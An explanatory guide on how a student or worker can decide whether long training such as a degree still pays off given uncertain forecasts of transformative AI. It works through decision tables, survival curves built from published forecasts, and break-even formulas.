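# Planning when transformative change may or may not be near

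## The decision and the two ways to get it wrong

Some investments, such as a university degree, a medical residency, an apprenticeship or a pension, take years to make and bring benefits over decades. Anyone who makes such an investment assumes, usually without saying so, that roughly the same things will be valued in thirty years as today. Planning for transformative change means deciding what to do when that assumption has a real chance of failing and nobody knows when it might. Most recent writing on the problem concerns artificial intelligence (AI), but the problem is older, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. People have lived for decades with the threat of nuclear annihilation, and long before that, religious groups expected Judgment Day, often on a specific date.

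A first-year computer science student has started a four-year degree and expects to work for about forty years after it. In her second term she reads that machines may be able to do her future job before she graduates. She can stay, leave, or change subject, and each option has a downside.

Oliver Kuperman was in nearly this position when he posted *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development?* (2025) on a forum for people who try to do as much good as they can. He was due to graduate in 2028 and could not finish a doctorate before 2031, while the betting site Manifold put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) before 2028 at about 48%. He was thinking of dropping out, or at least of switching majors. In the Gallup and Lumina poll that Zhang and Johnson report in *AI has students rethinking their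 majors*, 42% of students on bachelor's courses had had the same thought. The advisers, professors and parents they would normally ask "don't have any answers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *College students are in search of ‘AI-proof’ majors* (2026).

### Four terms

Transformative change means a change large enough to alter what skills, savings and careers are worth, for better or worse. Much of the AI literature sets a higher bar. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reserves "transformative AI" for AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser complains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter this definition imagine something far too small. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the industrial revolution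 moved them much more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. The definition is also hard to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several such definitions, calls it "far from obvious" what a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would amount to.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord counts AI as transformative once, for example, it could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because plans that come to fruition after it will probably be seriously disrupted. Our student's plans could fail well before then. If companies stop hiring junior programmers, her degree loses much of its value even if the world looks otherwise unchanged, so a forecast about Ord's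 threshold, or about AGI, is only a rough guide to her prospects.

The planning horizon is the number of years over which a decision is expected to produce its benefits. Ord puts it at about five years for a book, counting from the first plan until the book has had some effect on the world. For the student it is more than forty. Long training is any skill-building that takes years now and brings benefits over decades.

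Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Ord, for example, thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within the five years his book needs, and he treats a book that comes too late as worth nothing. If a book that comes in time is worth 100, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0, or 80. Ord had earlier believed there was no longer time for another book. After doing this calculation, he thinks he gave that argument too much weight, because the risk removes only a fifth of the value. A degree is less risky in one respect, because it pays a little every year, so a change fifteen years into a career doesn't affect the first fifteen years of earnings.

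### Four outcomes, two errors

The student controls whether she goes on training, but not whether the change comes soon. That gives four outcomes, where "soon" means early enough to take away most of the training's benefit.

| | The change comes soon | The change does not come soon |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep training** | Error: she has spent years and fees on a skill that now pays little | The training pays as it always has |
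| **Abandon training** | She has had those years for something else | Error: she works for decades without the skill or the qualification |

Students who take the forecasts seriously already live with both possibilities, that transformative change is near and that it isn't. The student memoir *College life with short AGI timelines* describes conversations about which dining halls have mice and about whether to carry iodine in case international tensions escalate.

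Ordinary career advice warns against abandoning a plan because of a change that then does not come. Hicks (2026), in *Davidson College President*, claims that a graduate with a four-year degree makes nearly a million dollars more. He runs a college and has reason to quote a large figure, and a difference in earnings between two groups doesn't show how much the degree raised any one person's earnings. Still, a student who abandons a degree risks losing something of that kind. Mowshowitz describes the same error with debt. Someone who borrows money believing the world will have ended by 2033 must still repay it in 2033 if the world is still there.

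The less familiar mistake is to carry on as usual when the change does come. In *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, Landymore quotes Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate, as saying that if automation will end a career by the end of the decade, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". On this view, the lost time matters more than the fees. A person with six working years left who spends four of them in college loses two thirds of her career.

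She discovers only afterwards that she has made one of the errors in the table, and making it doesn't mean she chose badly. Ord thinks there is a one-in-five chance he will regret writing his book, but he still thinks writing it is reasonable.

### Three kinds of change that call for different plans

The column headed "the change comes soon" groups together different predictions, because people mean quite different things when they say that AI will change everything. A second student in Landymore's article, Alice Blair, left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she was afraid she "might not be alive to graduate". Jurković expects her to be alive but out of work. Both fears seem to be reasons to leave college, but they support different plans.

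If the change ends lives, neither row of the table has any later payoff, and leaving college gains the student time but nothing in money or career. She could use the time to enjoy herself, but Mowshowitz thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for only a day or perhaps a month. Or she could work on making the catastrophe less likely, as Blair did, who now writes for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. That can be a good reason to leave, but it depends on whether this student would make a difference, and whether she would make a bigger one with the degree.

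If the change instead makes everyone rich, both errors are smaller. If she carried on with her degree, she wasted some years but is still rich, and if she left early, she is no richer than her classmates. This assumes that the wealth reaches everyone. Mowshowitz thinks that some such worlds need no preparation at all, but that in others it would be very important to have started with capital. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, expects people's fortunes to rise or fall largely together. He writes in the discussion under his post *You will be OK* that the outcome will depend more on politics than on economics. Several people who replied to him were not reassured, and it is hard to see what evidence available now could settle the matter.

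The remaining possibility is that particular skills become worthless while ordinary life continues. The student still has to pay rent and student loans, and most people still have jobs, but the one she trained for is gone. Her choice of training matters most in this case. Giving up training also helps her least here, because she will still have to earn a living. Changing subjects or taking a shorter, more general course serves her better than dropping out.

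Discussions of the whole economy tend to overlook this third possibility. In June 2025 Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Dallas Fed, part of the US central bank, published a chart of possible paths for American output per person up to 2050. Moneywise, in *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, describes one line that rises steeply towards abundance, one that drops to zero with the label "extinction", and a middle path on which AI adds about 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. The student whose skill has lost its value could be on the middle path, or even the steep one, because average output can rise while the people in one occupation do badly. Economists at the AI company Anthropic have since published scenarios in which this happens on a large scale, with the strongest growth accompanied by the greatest disruption for white-collar workers, as Axios reported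 in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

People confuse these cases even when they are trying to be clear. In *AI is a meteor, don't be a dinosaur*, Barak (2026) urged students to learn to use AI tools, and one reader thought he was telling them to try to survive something that would kill most of them. Barak replied that the article was about economic adaptation and the meteor was a metaphor. A student who changes her major because she fears extinction is adapting to economic change, which doesn't address the danger she fears.

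### Why "probably not" and "it might" settle nothing

Ord argues against the most common reason for ignoring near-term transformative change, which is that it probably won't happen. He gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor would be irresponsible to act as though experts had ruled out an eruption, even though they think it probably won't happen.

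Barak came close to the mayor's position and then qualified it. In a January 2026 addendum to *You will be OK*, he wrote that a more accurate title would have said that his readers will most likely be OK and should spend most of their time acting on that assumption. A commenter objected that people wear seat belts and avoid smoking to escape outcomes with a probability far below 50%, and put the threshold for ignoring a danger at well under 1%. Barak replied that he had likewise advised taking common-sense precautions against the bad outcomes people can influence, without dwelling on them constantly. He and the commenter therefore disagree less than the title suggests. Wearing a seat belt requires almost no sacrifice, though, unlike abandoning a degree, so the analogy supports easy precautions but is little help in judging demanding ones.

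The opposite argument, "It might happen", fails for the same reason. Joshua Clymer took a gap year as a second-year student at Columbia, and Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reports that he saw no point in spending two more years on a diploma. He thought there was a high chance that AI would replace most jobs within 20 years. That forecast alone doesn't make the diploma pointless, because he could still have up to eighteen years to use it. His stronger reason was that he wanted to work on AI safety immediately, while he could still help prevent a catastrophe. That reason depends on what else he could do with the two years, so it doesn't apply to a student who has no such alternative.

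Both slogans leave out the size of the errors. If carrying on wrongly would be four times as bad as abandoning wrongly, the two choices are equally good when the chance of the change is 20%, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. At any higher chance, it is better to abandon. If abandoning wrongly would instead be four times as bad, she should carry on unless the chance is above 80%. The chance at which the two choices are equally good is the break-even probability. Two students who agree about the future can have different break-even probabilities, and so make different choices, because one has a good job offer and the other has none.

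Ord argues that the uncertainty about AI is very unlikely to lift until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be left. A student who waits for more clarity is in effect choosing to stay in college for another term. She also can't spread her bets as an investor would. One of Barak's critics points out that most young people don't have the money to hedge against every possible future, and nobody can take four degrees at once.

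### The steps, in order

1. Put a probability on the change arriving within the planning horizon, and do it separately for each kind of change. A single year will not do. Ord's own estimate for transformative AI has its midpoint at 2038, but the range he considers 80% likely runs from 3 years away to 100.

2. Work out what each choice pays in each case, which means filling in the four cells of the table with real quantities. The cell for keeping on when the change comes is seldom zero, and the share of a skill's ordinary payoff that remains after the change is its retained value. One reply to Kuperman suggested that a degree might even gain value as a signal to employers, because AI will make it harder to tell applicants apart by setting them test work. This is speculation, but it shows why the cell needs an estimate. The row for abandoning needs one too, and it depends on what she would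 actually do instead.

3. Compare the errors. For each column, take the difference between the better choice and the worse one, and weight it by the column's probability. Mowshowitz calls the personal cost of being wrong "a key consideration", alongside the value of being right and the chance of each.

4. Commit in stages. She rarely has to choose between four more years and none. Josephine Timperman, a student in Ohio whom the Los Angeles Times interviewed, moved from business analytics to marketing when AI began to do the basic work she was learning, but she kept analytics as a minor and plans to return to it in a one-year master's course. Clymer's gap year was likewise a smaller step than withdrawing. What matters at each stage is how much the next commitment costs and which choices it closes off.

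5. Set a date for review and decide beforehand what would change the plan. Anton Korinek, one of the Anthropic economists, told Axios that the next year or two will show how rapidly AI's capabilities grow and how rapidly the technology spreads through the economy. The same economists warn that unrelated shocks could blur the early signals, and that their scenarios diverge sharply only towards 2030, which is when a student who starts a four-year degree in the autumn of 2026 will graduate. The signs she picks should be ones she can observe, such as whether firms still hire last year's graduates from her course. Ord compares the approach of AGI to walking uphill into a cloud, where the haze thickens gradually and the hikers cannot say at which step they entered it. If she waits for an announcement that the change has arrived, she may never get one.

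## Turning forecasts into probabilities for a plan

Forecasters tend to publish a single date, but the student deciding about her degree needs a survival curve, which gives the probability that the change has still not arrived by each of the next forty-odd years. She first decides which event would spoil her plan, then collects several forecasts and checks what each forecaster counts as the event and what each assumes. She then combines the forecasts into one curve, shifts it later by the time AI takes to get from the laboratory into her occupation, and reads off the probabilities for the years that matter to her.

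### Which event would spoil the plan

For her, the event comes in the year when employers stop paying new graduates of her course enough to justify the time it took. Nobody seems to forecast that, and the nearest published milestone is the "automated coder". Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define it in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The three belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress. Her event could come before the milestone, if firms stop hiring juniors while they still need senior engineers, or years after it, if AI companies automate their own coding long before banks do. The milestone would be even less useful to a medical resident.

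Definitions can move a forecast date by decades. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which the median AI expert gave even odds that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research is sceptical of that forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The two dates are about ninety years apart, but they don't contradict each other, because a system could match a laureate's intellectual work and still be unable to do physical jobs such as roofing.

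Some forecasts don't define the event they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score it. The student can't use this forecast because she can't tell whether her job would still exist if it came true.

### The newest forecasts and their conditions

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a range of probabilities for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, and so could automate all white-collar work.

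The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reports much later dates. Forecasts from Toby Ord and Metaculus, a site that pools predictions from the public, fall in between. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts about fifteen forecasters side by side, with their revisions up to April 2026, and is a convenient source of further forecasts. Interest rates offer some indirect evidence on timing, but they are more relevant to the question of saving.

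| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, if nobody slows AI down much | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that could automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | Median August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 | July 2026 |
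| Ord | Transformative AI (powerful enough, for example, to take over from humanity) | Median 2038 | 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI that outdoes a top-10% professional on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

The 2050 date in the last row applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that is 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's forecast implies a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. This figure is rough because multiplying the median answers to two questions doesn't necessarily give the median answer to the combined question.

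The AI Futures dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but one is at least possible. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. If the student thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown large enough to rule out arrival before 2028, then a 50% chance of arrival before 2028 without a slowdown becomes an overall chance of 0.7 × 50%, or 35%.

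### From a median to a yearly hazard

Most forecasters give a median, the date by which they think the change is as likely as not to have happened. To get a curve from it, the simplest assumption is that the yearly hazard, the chance of the change in a given year if it has not come before, stays the same. Call it h. The chance of getting through M years without the change is then (1 − h)^M. If M is the number of years to the median, that chance is one half, which gives

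h = 1 − 0.5^(1/M)

Counting from late 2026, the median forecasts are about 6 years away for Metaculus (2032), 12 for Ord (2038) and 24 for the panel (2050). If the yearly hazard (the chance that the change arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived already) is constant, these medians imply hazards of about 10.9%, 5.6% and 2.8%. The chance that the change has not arrived after t years is then 0.5^(t/M), where M is the median in years.

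A yearly hazard of 2.8% is too high for the panel's forecast because it treats 2050 as an ordinary median and ignores the condition "if it arrives before 2100". A 40% chance over 24 years corresponds to a yearly hazard of 1 − 0.6^(1/24), or about 2.1%. Over a 40-year career, overlooking the condition would lower the estimated chance of no change from 43% to 31%.

A constant hazard is also only an approximation. Compared with Ord's forecast, it somewhat overstates the chance that transformative AI comes in the first few years and greatly understates the chance that it comes very late. With a 12-year median, the formula gives a 25% chance within five years, while Ord gives about 20%. The formula puts the chance of waiting more than 40 years at only 10%, a level Ord's forecast doesn't reach until about 100 years.

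### Why mixing forecasts leaves a long tail

Suppose the student can't decide between a forecaster with a median of 6 years and another with a median of 24. She might be tempted to settle on 12, which is twice the one and half the other. She should instead average the two survival curves, year by year. Here is the chance, in each case, that the change has not yet arrived:

| | Year 4 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
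|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 6 years | 63% | 31% | 10% | 1% |
| Median of 12 years | 79% | 56% | 31% | 10% |
| Median of 24 years | 89% | 75% | 56% | 31% |
| Equal weight on 6 and 24 | 76% | 53% | 33% | 16% |

The mixture has a median of about 11 years, slightly earlier than the single 12-year forecast, and gives a higher chance of change in the next decade. But it also gives a 16% chance of no change by year 40, at the end of her career, compared with 10% under the 12-year forecast.

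The reason is that each year without the change is evidence for the longer forecast. Ten such years are much more likely under the 24-year forecast than under the 6-year one, so the weight on the 6-year forecast should drop from 50% to about 30%. The mixture's yearly hazard therefore falls from nearly 7% in the first year to about 3% after forty. Averaging the two hazards at the start and keeping the result fixed would leave out this decline and put the chance of no change by year 40 at only 6%.

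### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Mixing forecasts makes sense only if several of them deserve weight. Ord spends most of his essay for Forethought defending that premise. He thinks people should stop arguing over whether timelines are short or long and instead hold broad timelines.

One of Ord's reasons is that well-informed people have looked at the evidence for years and still disagree widely. To settle on a narrow range of dates, a person has to believe that the others are very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does, but Ord points out that among equals, the other person sees more clearly half the time. These well-informed people also come from different fields and use rules of thumb that no single person is in a position to judge.

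Ord's other reason is that the forecasters themselves are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, is well known for advocating short timelines. Yet in the forecast that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive by the end of 2028, the single most likely year. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. He gave a 28% chance that it would arrive in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. On this forecast, a planner who picked the most likely term would have about a one-in-three chance of being right.

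Ord finds the same shape in a collection of leading forecasts that the research institute Epoch AI put together in 2023, where every 80% range was at least fifty years wide. He suggests that it would be reasonable to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, whose medians were far apart but whose ranges overlapped a great deal. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

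Part of the disagreement is about definitions, though, which weakens the argument. If one forecaster is predicting when coding will be automated and another when every human job will be, averaging their forecasts produces a wide curve even if they agree about the future. Ord recognises the problem and shows each forecaster's definition beside the date. The forecasters may also not be equally credible, if some have been right more often.

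### The case for shorter and narrower dates

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Expecting what they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have worked well. On this record, giving cautious panels as much weight as company insiders produces forecasts that are too slow.

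The evidence behind the November forecasts comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. It spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's models had improved on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's own help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under even the most aggressive of their forecasts from less than three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was below 4%.

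They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the trend in "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. A similar projection from the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027, and one from employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's figure, the median was February 2027.

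The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on data from one company. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR would accept any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says that publishing the details would show others how to go faster, according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026). METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It added that the figure could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

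Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new dates move in the right direction but too far. He gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He calls a plan bad if it needs more time than transformative change in 2027 would allow, and equally bad if it fails when 2027 passes without such change. In *AI #194* he advises people to be ready for things to still look mostly normal when 2029 arrives.

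Todd's scores are a good reason to shift probability towards earlier dates, but they cover eighteen months and the student is asking about forty years. And as Epoch AI points out in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a person can expect benchmark scores to climb quickly and still expect human-level AI to be far off, if she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

The gap between the two camps is also narrower than it looks from the headlines. A 35–65% chance before 2028 leaves a 35–65% chance of 2028 or later, which must be spread over later years. The constant-hazard formula is a poor way to do this. With a median one year away, it gives a hazard of 50% a year, and so only about a one in a thousand chance that nothing has happened in ten years. Hardly anyone who has read the opposing arguments should be that confident. Ord's reasoning applies most directly to these later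 years, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic provide little evidence about them.

### How far one person's date can move

Jurković, the Harvard graduate who counted each year of college as a year lost from a short career, published planning advice in late 2024 based on a median forecast of AGI in three years, by the end of 2027. He defined AGI as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. On 12 February 2026 he added a note moving his median to the end of 2029. He wrote that his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish and that the gains had made less difference in the real world than he expected. On 17 November 2026 he returned his median to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and gave METR's report as the main reason.

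He is well informed, and METR published some of his measurements in the same month that he first revised his forecast. But a student who adopted his median each time and applied the constant-hazard formula would have put the chance of no AGI in the next four years at 40% in late 2024, 49% in February 2026 and 8% in November. If she had been undecided about dropping out, following his forecasts could have led her to choose dropping out at one point and staying at another.

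The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts just as often. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and the end of 2029 by that August, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A new model then moved the group's median for fully automated coding three to five years later than in *AI 2027*. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes that shift more to better modelling than to events in the world. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

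Crowd forecasts also change. Ord shows a chart in which the average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period.

The revisions shouldn't count against the forecasters, who publish their reasons and change their dates when the evidence changes. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* corrected his numbers in the same discussion and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". But a date that can move by two or three years within months is uncertain by at least that much. Waiting won't necessarily reduce the uncertainty. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its forecast, the project replied that it should on average, but that the range could widen if the change began to look further off.

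### From the laboratory to her occupation

All these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. The student's income depends on what employers do with it, and that usually takes longer.

One might expect the shortest delay at Anthropic, since its staff use models that nobody else has. They told METR that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. METR treated the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence, because it came from informal Slack polls and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company to the same degree. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

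Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work is growing. METR's best-known measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate. Naam looked at actual research work inside OpenAI and found that the length of task AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. He suspects that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. METR's finding of faster progress is about Anthropic alone, and Naam's criticism uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, so both could be right.

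Neither Naam nor METR measured how long AI takes to reach accountants or nurses, so the student has to guess at a delay and see how much it matters. A delay of d years moves the survival curve d years to the right. With equal weight on the 6-year and 24-year forecasts, a five-year delay raises the chance that her occupation is still intact in year 10 from 53% to 71%, but raises the chance in year 40 only from 16% to 19%. The delay matters most to someone choosing between a short course and a long one, or already halfway through a career.

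Some jobs could lose their value before transformative AI arrives. Ord thinks that in a scenario where it doesn't arrive until 2035, weaker systems may already have pushed unemployment into double digits by then. If her occupation loses its value three years before the forecasters' milestone, the year-10 figure falls from 53% to 45%.

### Reading off the probability

With real forecasts, the student might give half her weight to the AI Futures Project's November estimate, which puts the automation of white-collar work about a year away if she takes the middle of the range. She gives the other half to the Forecasting Research Institute panel, at a 2.1% chance of change each year. If she ignores the possibility of a slowdown, her chance of no change is 49% by year 4, roughly when she graduates, 40% by year 10 and 21% by year 40. With a two-year delay before AI reaches her occupation, the figures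 are 60%, 42% and 22%.

These probabilities cover every kind of change, but she can guess how to divide them by outcome. If she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the change, when it comes, will leave ordinary life intact and only make her skill lose its value, then the 58% chance of change by year 10 includes about a 39% chance of that outcome. The published forecasts give her little help with this division, so her estimate will be rough. She can decide separately whether to prepare for early arrival more than its probability warrants, based on how much her effort would matter in that case.

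She can also test which of her guesses deserve more thought. If she makes the faster forecast two years later, as Jurković did in February before he reversed himself, then in the calculation without the delay her chance of reaching graduation with no change rises from 49% to 66%, while her chance of reaching year 40 with no change stays at 21%. If she instead cuts the weight on the slower panel from a half to a quarter, her chance of reaching year 40 with no change drops to 11%. Whether AI will arrive in 2027 or 2029 is therefore worth arguing over when she is making a choice about the next few years, but for a forty-year career it matters more how seriously she takes the people who think AI is decades away.

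## Calculating whether long training still pays

The student now has a survival curve. She also needs to know what the degree costs, what it would be worth without transformative change, and how much less it would be worth with it.

A hypothetical degree costs a student $150,000 in fees and lost wages over four years, then raises her pay by $30,000 a year for forty years, from year 5 to year 44. The extra pay adds up to $1.2 million, but money decades away is worth less to her than money today. At a discount rate of 3%, she treats $103 next year as equal to $100 now, so she divides a payment t years away by 1.03^t. This makes the forty years of extra pay worth about $616,000 today.

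### If the change comes before graduation or never

Call the cost C, the discounted benefit B and the probability of the change p. Suppose that the change either comes before she graduates and wipes out the whole benefit, or doesn't come during her career at all. Training then has an expected value of (1 − p)B − C, and abandoning it has a value of zero. She should abandon it only if

p > (B − C)/B

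With the invented figures, the break-even probability is 466/616, or about 76%.

Comparing the two possible errors gives the same answer. If she leaves the degree and no change comes, she loses B − C, or $466,000. If she stays and the change comes, she loses $150,000. The first loss is about three times the second, so she should leave only if the odds of the change are better than about three to one.

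The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C, so a student who has both figures wrong by the same percentage still gets the right threshold. C includes only what she has yet to spend, so stopping makes less financial sense the closer she is to graduating.

### If the change can come in any year

A change in year 20 would leave her with fifteen years of higher pay, which the simple formula ignores. Suppose instead that the yearly hazard h is constant. She then has a probability of (1 − h)^t of still receiving the extra pay in year t, and the payment is worth

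$30,000 × ((1 − h)/1.03)^t

The hazard reduces the value of distant payments in the same way as a higher discount rate. A hazard of 8.4% combined with a discount rate of 3% is equivalent to a discount rate of about 12.4% alone, which makes the forty payments worth $150,000. The break-even hazard is therefore about 8.4% a year, or a median of roughly 8 years.

At that hazard rate, she has only about a 2% chance of finishing her career before the change. The degree can still break even when a student is almost certain that AI will make it worthless during her working life. If she knew the date of the change, the degree would pay for itself as long as she could work for at least about seven years first.

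If we count from late 2026, Metaculus's median forecast of 2032 gives an expected benefit of about $107,000, so the degree isn't worth its cost. Toby Ord's median of 2038 gives about $225,000, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, at 2.1% a year, gives about $408,000.

With equal weight on the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's much faster one, the student's expected benefit is about $205,000, or $55,000 more than the cost. Almost all of the benefit comes from the panel's forecast, because the degree is worth less than $2,000 under the fast one. Moving the fast forecast two years later adds only about $17,000. Cutting the panel's weight to a quarter lowers the expected benefit by about $100,000, and the degree no longer pays. She breaks even when the panel's weight is about 37%.

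These figures rest on two simplifications that largely cancel out. The first is that she loses the whole $150,000 on the first day, which makes the degree look worse than it is, because she could leave if the change came in her second year and keep the rest. The second is that she earns the full $30,000 premium from her first year of work, whereas graduates usually start with a smaller advantage that grows. If the premium instead rises steadily from $15,000 to $45,000, with the cost still paid up front, the break-even hazard falls from 8.4% to 6.2%, because more of the money comes in later years, which she may not reach before the change. If she also spreads the cost over four years and stops paying when the change comes, the break-even hazard rises back to 7.8%.

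### What the degree is worth afterwards

So far the change has left the degree worth nothing. A programmer whose employer no longer needs her to write code may still earn more than she would have without a degree, for instance by checking what the machines produce or by moving into a job that requires a degree of any kind. Let k be the retained value, as a share of B. A change before graduation then leaves her with kB, and the break-even probability becomes

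p = (B − C)/((1 − k)B)

If k is 10%, the threshold rises from 76% to 84%. Once k reaches C/B (about 24% here), the threshold reaches 100% and the training pays however soon the change comes.

Smaller values of k can also determine whether the degree pays off when the change may come in any year. Under the Metaculus median, the degree fell about $43,000 short of its cost, and a retained value of about 8% would make up the difference. For the student with the mixed forecast, a retained value of 10% raises the expected benefit from $205,000 to $246,000. She may therefore gain more from an hour spent finding out what people with her degree do when they leave programming than from an hour spent on forecasts.

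Retained value, k, is a share of the premium (the extra pay that comes from having the degree) rather than of the whole salary. If graduates earn $80,000 and other workers earn $47,000, the premium is $33,000. A 10% cut in graduates' pay alone reduces the premium by $8,000, so k falls to about 76%. If everyone's pay falls by 10%, k is 90%.

It can also be above 100%. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, use text-based data to show that new technologies tend to require skilled workers at first and depend on them less with age. In their model, a faster flow of new technology from the 1970s onwards raises the college premium by 32%, and the rise begins to reverse in the 2010s. A graduate who enters an occupation just as AI arrives could gain for some years before she loses. But this pattern comes from technologies that needed people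 to run them, and an AI that could do all white-collar work would not need people to run it.

### What else she could do with the years

The calculation has also assumed that leaving college gives her nothing beyond the fees and wages already included in C. Nikola Jurković's argument against spending a short career in college implies that there is something more. Call it G, the extra gain from having spent the years differently if the change does come. Keeping on wrongly now costs C + G instead of C, and the break-even probability becomes

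p = (B − C)/(B + G)

If G is $200,000, the threshold falls from 76% to about 57%. The retained value needed to make training safe in every case rises from 24% to 57%, because the degree would have to make up for $350,000.

G is easy to overestimate. It covers only things that matter more because the change comes, such as savings that grow enormously in value afterwards or work that makes the change go better. An ordinary job during the four years adds nothing to G, because those wages are already in C. A job offer that pays $50,000 a year above the ordinary wage doesn't belong in G either, because she would have the money whether or not the change came. The extra pay adds $200,000 to C, which lowers the threshold to 43%.

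Our student has about a 51% chance of seeing the change by the end of year 4, and a margin of $55,000 in favour of staying. A G of about $107,000 would cancel that margin. G is close to zero for someone with no particular plan. For someone like Joshua Clymer, who wanted to work on AI safety straight away, it could be the largest number in the calculation and the hardest to estimate, because a person who badly wants to leave can justify almost any figure.

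Retained value and outside gains can go into the same formula:

p = (B − C)/((1 − k)B + G)

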